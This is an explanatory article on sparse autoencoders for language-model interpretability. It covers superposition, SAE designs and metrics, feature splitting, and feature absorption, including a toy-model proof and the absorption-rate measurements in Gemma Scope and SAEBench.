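# Non-canonical features in sparse autoencoders: absorption, hedging and dependence on the random seed

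## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of a canonical feature set

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that humans can follow. When SAEs first gave good results on language models, in 2023, some researchers hoped they would reveal one complete list of the elementary features that the larger network really uses, and that any competent training run would find the same list. Experiments since 2024 have produced several kinds of evidence against this, and understanding the disputes about them often requires knowing how an SAE works and what its training optimises.

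### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. A list of *n* activations is a vector, a point in *n*-dimensional space. Most SAE experiments use activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Others use activations from the MLP layers, the blocks of artificial neurons inside the model.

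Most single neurons are hard to interpret, even though they seem like the natural thing to study. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these polysemantic.

The alternative is to look for directions in activation space, whether or not they line up with neurons. On this view, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

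A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

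They call this packing of more features than dimensions "superposition". Directions that are not quite perpendicular interfere, so one feature's presence looks like the faint presence of others. This interference stays small if features are rare, because they are then seldom active at the same time. Rarity also makes it possible in principle to undo the packing, because a long vector that is mostly zeros can often be recovered from a shorter one. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over from toy networks to real ones.

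### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Two groups applied SAEs to language models in parallel in 2023. One published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023); the other was Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, at the AI company Anthropic. The design is simple. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $f(x)$, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

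$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each entry $f_i$ is a latent. Its row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ determines when it fires (when $f_i$ is above zero), and its column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The decoder directions together make up the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ is a cut-off that sets low values to zero, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. Early papers also called the latents "features", which is unfortunate because later work disputes whether a latent matches a feature of the network.

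Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. With a dictionary of fixed size, an SAE that activates fewer latents generally reconstructs $x$ less accurately. Neither term measures interpretability, but researchers hoped that a sparse and accurate code would be the interpretable one.

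In the SAEs of 2023, $\sigma$ was ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and $S$ was the L1 norm, the sum of all latent activations. L1 is easy to optimise, but it penalises how strongly latents activate as well as how many are active. If a latent's direction matches a feature exactly and the feature is present with strength $a$, the loss for an activation $f$ is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$. This is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$, so training shrinks the activation below the true value. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues held the decoder directions to length one.

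Three later designs avoid the L1 penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied TopK to language models at OpenAI. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed that rule by keeping the *nk* largest activations across a batch of *n* inputs, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. In one of their SAEs, a single latent fired on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch, so an input's code does not depend on the other inputs in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

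JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own threshold. A latent outputs zero below its threshold and keeps its full value above it. The penalty counts the active latents directly. Because this count changes in steps, it provides no useful gradient for training, so the method estimates one from inputs whose values fall close to the threshold. The drawback is that users cannot set how many latents fire, as they can with TopK and BatchTopK, and have to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial.

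### Measuring an SAE

The width of an SAE is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number that fire on one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Much of the later research uses Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models.

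Raw reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$. One minus that ratio is the explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the mean. Another test is to put the reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. With a 16-million-latent SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older metric, which compares this loss in performance with the loss from deleting the activations. Claims that an SAE captures "most" of a model need some care because how good an SAE appears depends on the metric.

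Good reconstruction at low L0 does not prove that an SAE's latents are good. Gao and colleagues note the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation. It could reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent firing per input, but a researcher would learn nothing from it.

Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, which can differ. In a small replication that appears alongside *Towards Monosemanticity*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two. He thought this reasonable, since the encoder has to distinguish a feature from its neighbours, while the decoder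 only has to reproduce it.

None of these measures shows whether a latent tracks a particular concept. To test that, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations from labelled examples, such as words that do and do not start with S. The probe gives a benchmark for how well one direction can pick out the concept. A *k*-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses only the best *k* latents (or neurons). If it does well with *k* = 1, a single latent is enough to detect the concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of probe to find latents for the first letter of a word.

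### The hope for a canonical list

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" which the method would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. They also had some evidence that their latents were more than accidents of training. They trained a second language model from a different random seed, fitted an SAE to it, and matched each latent from the first model to its closest counterpart. The median correlation between the activations of a latent and its best match was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. The summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* was optimistic, and described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as "engineering rather than science".

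In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no alternatives, a complete set includes every feature that the network uses, and an atomic set contains nothing that divides into smaller features. The prime numbers meet similar conditions as the building blocks of whole numbers under multiplication. Anyone who looks for these building blocks arrives at the same list. The list would be incomplete without 7, and it would not be atomic if it included 6, since 6 is 2 × 3.

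The later findings challenge different parts of this definition. SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different latents, which counts against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues found that small dictionaries miss features that larger ones contain, which counts against completeness, and that many latents in large dictionaries break down into simpler ones, which counts against atomicity. Absorption and hedging raise the more basic question of whether a latent matches the feature it appears to represent. In absorption, a general latent does not activate on some inputs because a more specific latent already includes its direction. In hedging, an SAE with too few latents mixes parts of correlated features into a single latent.

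The hope that an SAE will recover a network's canonical features combines two claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the other. The first is that the network has a canonical set of features. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards something like this when they remarked that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, though they admitted they had no satisfactory definition of a feature. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The second claim is that an SAE finds the canonical set. Nearly all the experiments test this second claim, and Leask and colleagues say they do not know whether canonical units exist.

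### Feature splitting

The first sign that SAEs might not find a canonical set of features came in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on the same activations. They looked at the latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, the SAE with 4,096 had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. The researchers called this feature splitting.

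The three latents in the middle dictionary were all interpretable. One fires mostly on letters in base64 strings and another mostly on digits. The digit latent lowers the predicted probability that the next token is a digit, apparently because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into a single token. The researchers could not explain the third latent until they decoded the strings and found that it fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for that distinction, so splitting seemed at first like a way to discover new features.

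Feature splitting also seemed harmless. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that true features come in tight clusters with similar directions, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad latent. If so, a wider SAE would show the same features in finer detail, the exact number of latents would not matter much, and a narrow SAE would give a usable summary of a large model. Chanin and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of SAEs, agree that splitting need not be a problem. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found one latent for words that start with lower-case "l" and another for upper-case "L". A *k*-sparse probe for the letter improves sharply when it can use two latents instead of one, so both latents are easy to find, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single latent.

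But the map comparison requires the fine latents to nest neatly inside the coarse ones, and Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge as well as split from one width to the next. They also found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics, and wondered whether the L1 penalty was making the SAE too sparse. They thought the model probably does represent some of these combinations of word and context separately, since that lets it predict the next word more precisely. They also acknowledged that if some features form continuous families, there may be no definite number of features.

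A small example from Leask and colleagues shows how sparsity alone could produce such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give one to each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. An SAE with nine latents can give one to each coloured shape, so a blue square activates only one. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. If the penalty counts active latents, it is half as large for the second SAE. With an L1 penalty, and with "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length one, the two separate latents give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a combined latent gives √2, or about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower for the dictionary that contains "blue square" and lacks "blue". If real splitting is often of this kind, widening an SAE moves it away from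 atomic features, and more engineering at larger scale would not help. The base64 latents do not show which account is right.

Colour and shape vary independently, but many features depend on one another. Chanin and colleagues call one feature the parent of another, the child, if the parent is present whenever the child is. "Dog" is the parent of "poodle" because every poodle is a dog. In a dictionary with a separate latent for each feature, both latents would fire whenever a text mentions a poodle. The sparsity penalty increases the loss for the second latent, even though "poodle" already implies "dog".

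## How the sparsity penalty causes feature absorption

In September 2024, Chanin and colleagues reported that an SAE can avoid this extra penalty by leaving the parent's latent inactive when the child is present. Only the child's latent fires, and its decoder adds both directions to the reconstruction. They called this feature absorption. They discovered it through a Gemma Scope latent that fires on words starting with S, with a few exceptions such as "short". The training loss explains why an SAE would learn these seemingly arbitrary exceptions.

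### One latent in place of two

Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", where $p$ and $c$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Suppose the SAE has a latent for "short" but none for "snake". If we ignore everything else the model represents about these words, the activation for "snake" is $p$ and for "short" is $p+c$. No input contains $c$ without $p$, because "short" starts with S.

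The table compares the dictionary that researchers hoped for with one that has absorption.

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder | Activation on "snake" | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S", no absorption | $p$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| "Short", no absorption | $c$ | $c$ | 0 | 1 |
| "Starts with S", with absorption | $p-c$ | $p$ | 1 | 0 |
| "Short", with absorption | $c$ | $p+c$ | 0 | 1 |

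Without absorption, both latents fire on "short" and their decoders add up to $p+c$. With absorption, the encoder of the "starts with S" latent has a negative component along $c$. On "short", the contributions from $p$ and $c$ cancel, because $(p-c)\cdot(p+c)=1-1=0$, so the latent stays off. The "short" latent fires on the same inputs as before, but its decoder now supplies both $p$ and $c$. The reconstruction is the same in both dictionaries, but the one with absorption uses one active latent instead of two.

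The general latent detects "starts with S, except for 'short'", but a researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it would see "snake", "sun" and "seven" and reasonably label it "starts with S". The SAE still contains the information about the first letter of "short", but in the decoder of a latent that appears to be about only that word. This is why *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up paper, treats absorption as worse than ordinary feature splitting. When an "L" latent splits into upper-case and lower-case latents, both are still about the letter, whereas a "lion" latent that absorbs the letter represents lions and the letter L together.

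The substitution works because the child never appears without the parent. If "short" could occur without "starts with S", the "short" latent would add $p$ to inputs that lack it. Two independent features, such as a colour and a shape, produce three kinds of input (colour only, shape only, and both), so an SAE needs three latents to represent each kind with one active latent. A parent and its child produce only two kinds, the parent alone and the parent with the child, so two latents are enough. Absorption can therefore happen in a dictionary with exactly one latent per feature, whereas the "blue square" latents of the earlier example require a wider one.

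### A toy model with four features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so it is hard to show that co-occurrence causes the exceptions. In the first version of their paper, Chanin and colleagues said only that absorption was "likely a logical consequence" of the sparsity loss. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tested the idea on artificial data.

The SAE's task was about as easy as it could be. The data contained four features, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. The directions were at right angles to each other, so there was no superposition, and each feature had strength 1 when present. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The SAE had four latents and an L1 penalty, and it trained on 100 million activations from this data.

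When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Each latent's encoder and decoder lined up with one feature.

The researchers then made one of the rarer features appear only when the common feature was present, so that it became a child of that feature. It was still present on 5% of inputs, or one in five of those that contained the parent. The retrained SAE showed full absorption. The parent's latent had the right decoder direction, but its encoder had a negative component along the child. The child's latent had a decoder that mixed parent and child. The SAE still recovered the two independent features correctly.

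In the sample activations, the parent's latent was 0.99 when the parent was present alone and 0 when the child was also present. In the second case, the child's latent was 1.42. This is close to √2, the length of $p+c$, as expected if a decoder of length one has to reproduce both features by itself.

The two runs differ only in whether one feature depends on another, so the shape of the dictionary and the interference between features cannot explain the result. The same pattern appeared between the parent and its child under superposition, with ten features squeezed into nine dimensions and a cosine similarity of about ±0.1 between each pair of directions.

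### Why absorption lowers the loss

The later version of the paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, includes a proof. Chanin and colleagues define a family of SAEs with a dial, $\delta$, that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder and decoder directions for the parent's latent (1) and the child's latent (2) are:

$$e_1 = p-\delta c,\qquad d_1 = p$$

$$e_2 = c,\qquad d_2 = c+\delta p$$

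If only the parent is present, the input is $p$. Latent 1 has an activation of 1 and latent 2 is off, so the reconstruction is $p$. If both are present, the input is $p+c$, and the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,p+(c+\delta p)=p+c.$$

The parent's latent contributes less as $\delta$ rises, and the child's latent makes up exactly the difference. If neither feature is present, both latents are off. Reconstruction is therefore perfect at every value of $\delta$, so only the sparsity term of the loss can differ between these SAEs.

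Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent is present alone. The expected L1 penalty, leaving out the weight $\lambda$, is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}.$$

The loss falls by $p_{11}$ for each unit of $\delta$. If the child ever occurs, however rarely, more absorption lowers the loss, so the minimum within this family is at $\delta=1$.

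There is a wrinkle in the normalisation. The direction $d_2=c+\delta p$ has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is more than one whenever there is any absorption. Some of the saving in the proof therefore comes from lengthening the decoder, the loophole that Bricken and colleagues closed by holding decoder directions to length one. Closing it here means dividing $d_2$ by its length and multiplying the activation of the child's latent by the same amount. When both features are present, the penalty becomes

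$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

The slope of this expression is $-1+\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is negative for every $\delta$, so the conclusion still holds, but the reduction is smaller. The following values are calculated from the two formulas for an input with both features.

| $\delta$ | L1 in the appendix | L1 with unit-length decoders | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
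| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The same arithmetic applies to the toy model, where the parent is present alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. Without absorption, the two latents contribute $0.20\times1+0.05\times2=0.30$ to the average L0. With full absorption, they contribute $0.20+0.05=0.25$. The expected L1 penalty falls from 0.30 to $0.20+0.05\times1.41$, or about 0.27. With the appendix's longer decoder, it would fall to 0.25. These figures are calculated from the toy model's settings, not measured, and exclude the two independent features, which add 0.10 in every case.

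A saving of 0.03 is small, but nothing in the loss opposes it, because the reconstruction error is zero either way.

With unit-length decoder vectors, no SAE that reproduces $p$ and $p+c$ exactly can have a lower L1 penalty on either input than full absorption. The appendix compares only the SAEs in its own family, but the result holds more generally. The reconstruction is a sum of unit vectors, each multiplied by an activation, so its length cannot exceed the sum of the activations, which is the L1 penalty. The penalty must therefore be at least √2 on $p+c$ and at least 1 on $p$. Full absorption reaches both minimums, while the dictionary that researchers would like to find reaches only the minimum on $p$.

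### SAEs without an L1 penalty

Later designs that replace the L1 penalty still favour absorption, because they limit or penalise the number of active latents, and absorption reduces that number too.

Without absorption, "short" uses two of a TopK SAE's *k* active latents, one for the word and one for its first letter. With absorption, it uses only one, so the SAE can use the other for a feature of the input that it would otherwise have left out. This lowers the reconstruction error instead of the penalty. In a BatchTopK SAE, the spare activation can go to a different input in the same batch.

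Chanin and colleagues tested whether absorption also occurs without an L1 term in the loss, using a BatchTopK SAE on 12 mutually orthogonal features. The parent feature was present on 40% of inputs, and the child on 60% of those inputs. Each of the other ten features was present on 15% of inputs, independently. With *k* set to 2, absorption between parent and child was again very clear.

Absorption helped because, at the chosen rates, an average input contained $0.40+0.24+1.50=2.14$ features, slightly more than the budget of two latents. Keeping the parent's latent off whenever the child is present lowers the average number of active latents to 1.90, which is within the budget. The experiment does not show what happens when the budget is comfortably larger than the number of features present, where freeing a latent would have little value. SAEs on language models rarely have such a large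 budget, since they leave some of the model's activation unexplained and one more active latent would nearly always help.

JumpReLU SAEs, which include the Gemma Scope SAEs where absorption was first observed, have a penalty on the number of active latents. Partial absorption does not reduce this penalty, because a parent's latent counts the same at half strength as at full strength (see the last column of the table). The incentive is therefore to switch the parent's latent off altogether, while the child's decoder supplies the whole of $p$. The threshold makes this easier, because the encoder only has to bring the latent's value below it rather than cancel the parent's direction completely.

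### The asymmetry between encoder and decoder

Absorption is recognisable in the weights. The parent's latent has encoder direction $p-c$ and decoder direction $p$, while the child's has encoder direction $c$ and decoder direction $p+c$. In both latents, the cosine similarity between encoder and decoder is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, compared with 1 for a latent that has learned its feature correctly in the toy model. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that hedging instead mixes the second feature into the encoder and decoder about equally.

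A low similarity is weak evidence of absorption by itself. The encoder also has to distinguish similar features, as Nanda pointed out, and this lowers the similarity too. Both causes were present in the toy model with superposition, where the encoder of the parent's latent had a negative component along the child and also adjusted to reduce interference from the unrelated features.

More than one set of weights can implement absorption. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* gives an example in which the child's latent has the same direction, $p+c$, for its encoder and decoder, with an encoder offset of −1. Its value is $1-1=0$ on "snake" and $2-1=1$ on "short", so it fires on the right inputs. The parent's latent is the same as before. A search for latents with mismatched encoders and decoders would therefore find the parent's latent but miss the child's.

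Both arrangements need a parent's latent whose encoder has a negative component that its decoder lacks. Making the encoder and decoder share weights tests this explanation, because the parent's latent then cannot have this difference. Using $p-c$ for both would subtract "short" from the reconstruction of "snake", and using $p$ for both would make the latent fire on "short". *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tested tied weights, and the SAE recovered the true features both in the four-feature model and in superposition, although reconstruction in superposition was no longer perfect.

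### Where the proof's assumptions fail

The proof applies to a strict hierarchy of two perpendicular features that always have the same strength, in an SAE with a latent for each. The final abstract of *A is for Absorption* states more broadly that optimising for sparsity causes absorption "whenever the underlying features form a hierarchy". In further toy experiments that relax some of the assumptions, absorption usually weakens but doesn't disappear.

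In one experiment, the parent's strength varied slightly around 1. The child's latent cannot match this variation, because a single activation scales both parts of its decoder together. Chanin and colleagues call the result partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent was 1.27 and the parent's latent still fired, at 0.22. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.90, its latent fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it was off. The parent's latent acted as a correction, adding whatever the child's latent had not supplied.

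The unit-length formula fits these values well, giving activations of 0.22 for the parent's latent and 1.27 for the child's at $\delta=0.78$. Absorption is presumably incomplete because latents can only add to the reconstruction. If the child's latent supplied all of $p$, no other latent could subtract the excess on inputs where the parent is weaker than usual.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* also tested an imperfect hierarchy, in which the child appeared with its parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The outcome depended on the weight of the L1 penalty. When the child was present, the parent's latent dropped to 0.61 at a weight of 0.005 and did not fire at 0.02. At the higher weight, the SAE poorly reconstructed the rare inputs where the child appeared alone. The child's latent had a value of 0.70 on these inputs, and its decoder was an almost equal mix of the two features,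 so it added about half of the child's direction and about half of the parent's, although the parent was absent. A strong enough sparsity penalty can therefore produce absorption even when absorption makes the reconstruction worse.

The same post argues that absorption will happen whenever features co-occur, and that co-occurrence is the norm because almost any statement of the form "X is Y" describes a case of it, such as "dogs are animals" or "the sky is blue". The argument looks sound for the first example, which is a strict hierarchy. The second is a looser correlation, since the sky is often grey. The experiments tested only co-occurrence rates of 100% and 95%, so they do not show how loose a correlation can become before the parent's latent fires normally again.

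The assumption that both features have latents is the least realistic one for a language model. *Broken Latents*, a sequel to the toy models, found that tied weights no longer prevent absorption when the SAE has fewer latents than there are true features. A parent such as "starts with S" also has thousands of children, and a dictionary with 16,000 latents cannot have one for each. The proof covers a single pair and does not predict which words will get a latent. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to families with several children, using a different formula for when a shared direction gives a lower loss. For the simple mechanism, a word can absorb its first letter only if the SAE has a latent that responds to that word, so a wider SAE, with latents for more words, has more opportunities for absorption.

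## Feature absorption measured in language models

To look for absorption in a real language model, researchers need a general feature that they can label reliably on thousands of words. Chanin and colleagues chose a word's first letter, which is easy to check and is the parent of every word that starts with it. A language model receives "short" as a single token, without its letters, so it can report that the word starts with S only if it learned this during training.

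### The first-letter task

Each prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. For example, after "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M", the prompt ends with "dog has the first letter:", and the model should continue with "D". Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which names first letters well regardless of word length, although it gets worse at spelling whole words as they get longer. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the word being spelled ("dog" in this example), not at the end of the prompt, where the model answers.

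They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the other 20%. The probe is a fair standard for a latent to meet. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary in activation space, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Linear probes and JumpReLU latents have the same kind of boundary, so if a probe can recognise S words, a single latent with the right weights could do it equally well.

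Chanin and colleagues then ran the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the same activations. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with that letter's probe. One latent, or at most a couple, usually stood out clearly. Using a *k*-sparse probe with *k* = 1 to choose the latent gave nearly identical results.

A latent's precision is the share of the words activating it that start with the letter, and its recall is the share of the words starting with the letter that activate it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. No SAE matched the probes on F1. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

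On average, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0–12 and 50–100 in layers 13–25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as optimal values, because the best L0 differs between letters. Rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 at the lowest L0.

Absorption could explain the low recall in the sparsest SAEs, but so could latents that need too strong a signal to fire. To tell these apart, one has to examine a word that the latent misses and check whether other latents represent the feature instead.

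### Latents 6510 and 1085

The main example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on the token " short" (with a leading space), although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of that word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so anyone who looked at the inputs that activate it would label it a detector for "short".

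The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on the words it detects. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by its overlap with that direction, so the two latents contribute about the same amount.

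Chanin and colleagues next tested whether the model uses this contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero and put the changed reconstruction back into the model, along with the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that the SAE's errors would not affect the result. They then measured the model's score (logit) for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.

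The result of this first ablation has another possible explanation. Latent 1085 also encodes the identity of the word "short", and the model might use that to retrieve the spelling. Removing the latent would then ruin the answer even if its small "starts with S" component had no effect.

The second ablation separates the two. If $d$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p$ is the probe direction, both of length one, the part of $d$ that does not point along the probe is

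$$d' = d-(d\cdot p)\,p.$$

The researchers replaced $d$ with $d'$ before they ablated latent 1085, so the ablation removed everything the latent contributes except its component along the probe. This hardly affected the model's answer, so the large effect of the first ablation must have come from the "starts with S" component. That component makes up only about 1.4% of the squared length of $d$, since the cosine similarity between $d$ and the probe is 0.12 (0.12² = 0.0144).

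In another experiment, researchers tried to change the first letter that the model gives for a word by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and raising the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs in layers 7–9, the average effect was often substantial, but the model's answer switched completely for some words and did not change at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because setting the letter's latent to zero removes nothing if a word's own latent supplies the letter. The edits worked better in SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000.

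### The absorption rate

To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they calculate for each letter in four steps.

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best single latent for a *k*-sparse probe, and add another as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03. If a letter has split into upper-case and lower-case latents, this step finds both.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
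3. For each of these words, estimate how much ablating each active latent would lower the score for the correct letter. The estimate uses integrated gradients, a cheaper approximation to removing the latents one by one.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0.

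The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

The researchers chose the three thresholds by inspecting examples. They say each lies near the middle of a range of values that work about equally well: 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 increase, just above 0 to 0.05 for the cosine similarity, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the ablation margin. The "short" example passes the thresholds easily.

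The F1 threshold also separates splitting from absorption by size. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of S words, all of which the main latent misses. Adding it to the probe raises recall by one percentage point and F1 by roughly 0.01, so the latent stays out of the main set and the metric can count its words as absorbed. A latent that covers 10% of S words would pass the threshold and become a main latent, so the metric can count this larger gap in the general latent's coverage as a harmless split.

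Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. As expected from the mechanism, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. They found no obvious pattern across layers, and rates differed widely between letters.

Gemma Scope SAEs all use JumpReLU, so the researchers also trained L1-penalized SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on Llama. Absorption occurred in these as well, which shows that it is not limited to JumpReLU or Gemma. Because of limited computing power, they trained too few SAEs to rank the designs.

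### What the rate leaves out

Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate only in layers 0–17 of Gemma-2-2B, the first two-thirds of the model, because the metric doesn't work in later layers. To answer the prompt, the model copies information about the word's first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, at around layer 18. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, so the metric would give a rate of zero even if absorption continued. They believe that absorption does continue in later layers, but they cannot show that the model uses the absorbing latents there.

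They also expect the metric to underestimate absorption in the layers where it works. It requires every main latent to be completely off, which excludes partial absorption. It also requires one latent to have a much larger effect than any other, so it misses words where two or three latents absorb the feature together. The rate would be slightly higher if the ablation measure compared the correct letter with its strongest rival instead of with the average of the other letters.

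This caution suited the original purpose of proving that absorption happens. It is less suitable for comparing SAEs, because a design that turned full absorption into partial absorption would appear to have eliminated it.

### The revised metric in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) revised the metric for *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests that they ran on more than 200 SAEs of seven types. When they inspected examples by hand, they found that in some SAEs most cases of absorption were partial, involved several absorbing latents, or both. Their version drops the ablation and measures how much each latent contributes to the reconstruction along the probe direction.

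The procedure starts as before, with probes for the letters and main latents chosen by the 0.03 rule. For a given word, let $f_i$ be the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $p$ the letter's probe direction. The main latents and the absorbing latents contribute

$$M=\sum_{i\in\text{main}} f_i\,(d_i\cdot p),\qquad A=\sum_{i\in\text{absorbing}} f_i\,(d_i\cdot p).$$

If the probe classifies the word correctly and $M$ is less than the component of the model's own activation along $p$, the word's absorption score is

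$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

Otherwise the score is zero. The result for an SAE is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

In the toy model with partial absorption, the child's latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent's own latent supplied 0.22, so the new score is 0.78. The original metric would not count this input as absorption, because the parent's latent is still on. The new score needs no ablation, so it also works in every layer and for tasks where the model cannot easily answer a prompt.

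Unlike the original rate, the SAEBench score gives no evidence that the model uses the absorbing latents. Its definition includes an optional minimum cosine similarity with the probe, minimum share of the letter's direction and maximum number of absorbing latents, but the published settings (−1, 0 and the size of the dictionary) switch off all three. Every other active latent with a positive component along the probe then counts as absorbing, including any that overlap with the probe by chance, as some must when features are in superposition. The original rate probably undercounts absorption, while the SAEBench score may overcount it, and the two numbers are not comparable.

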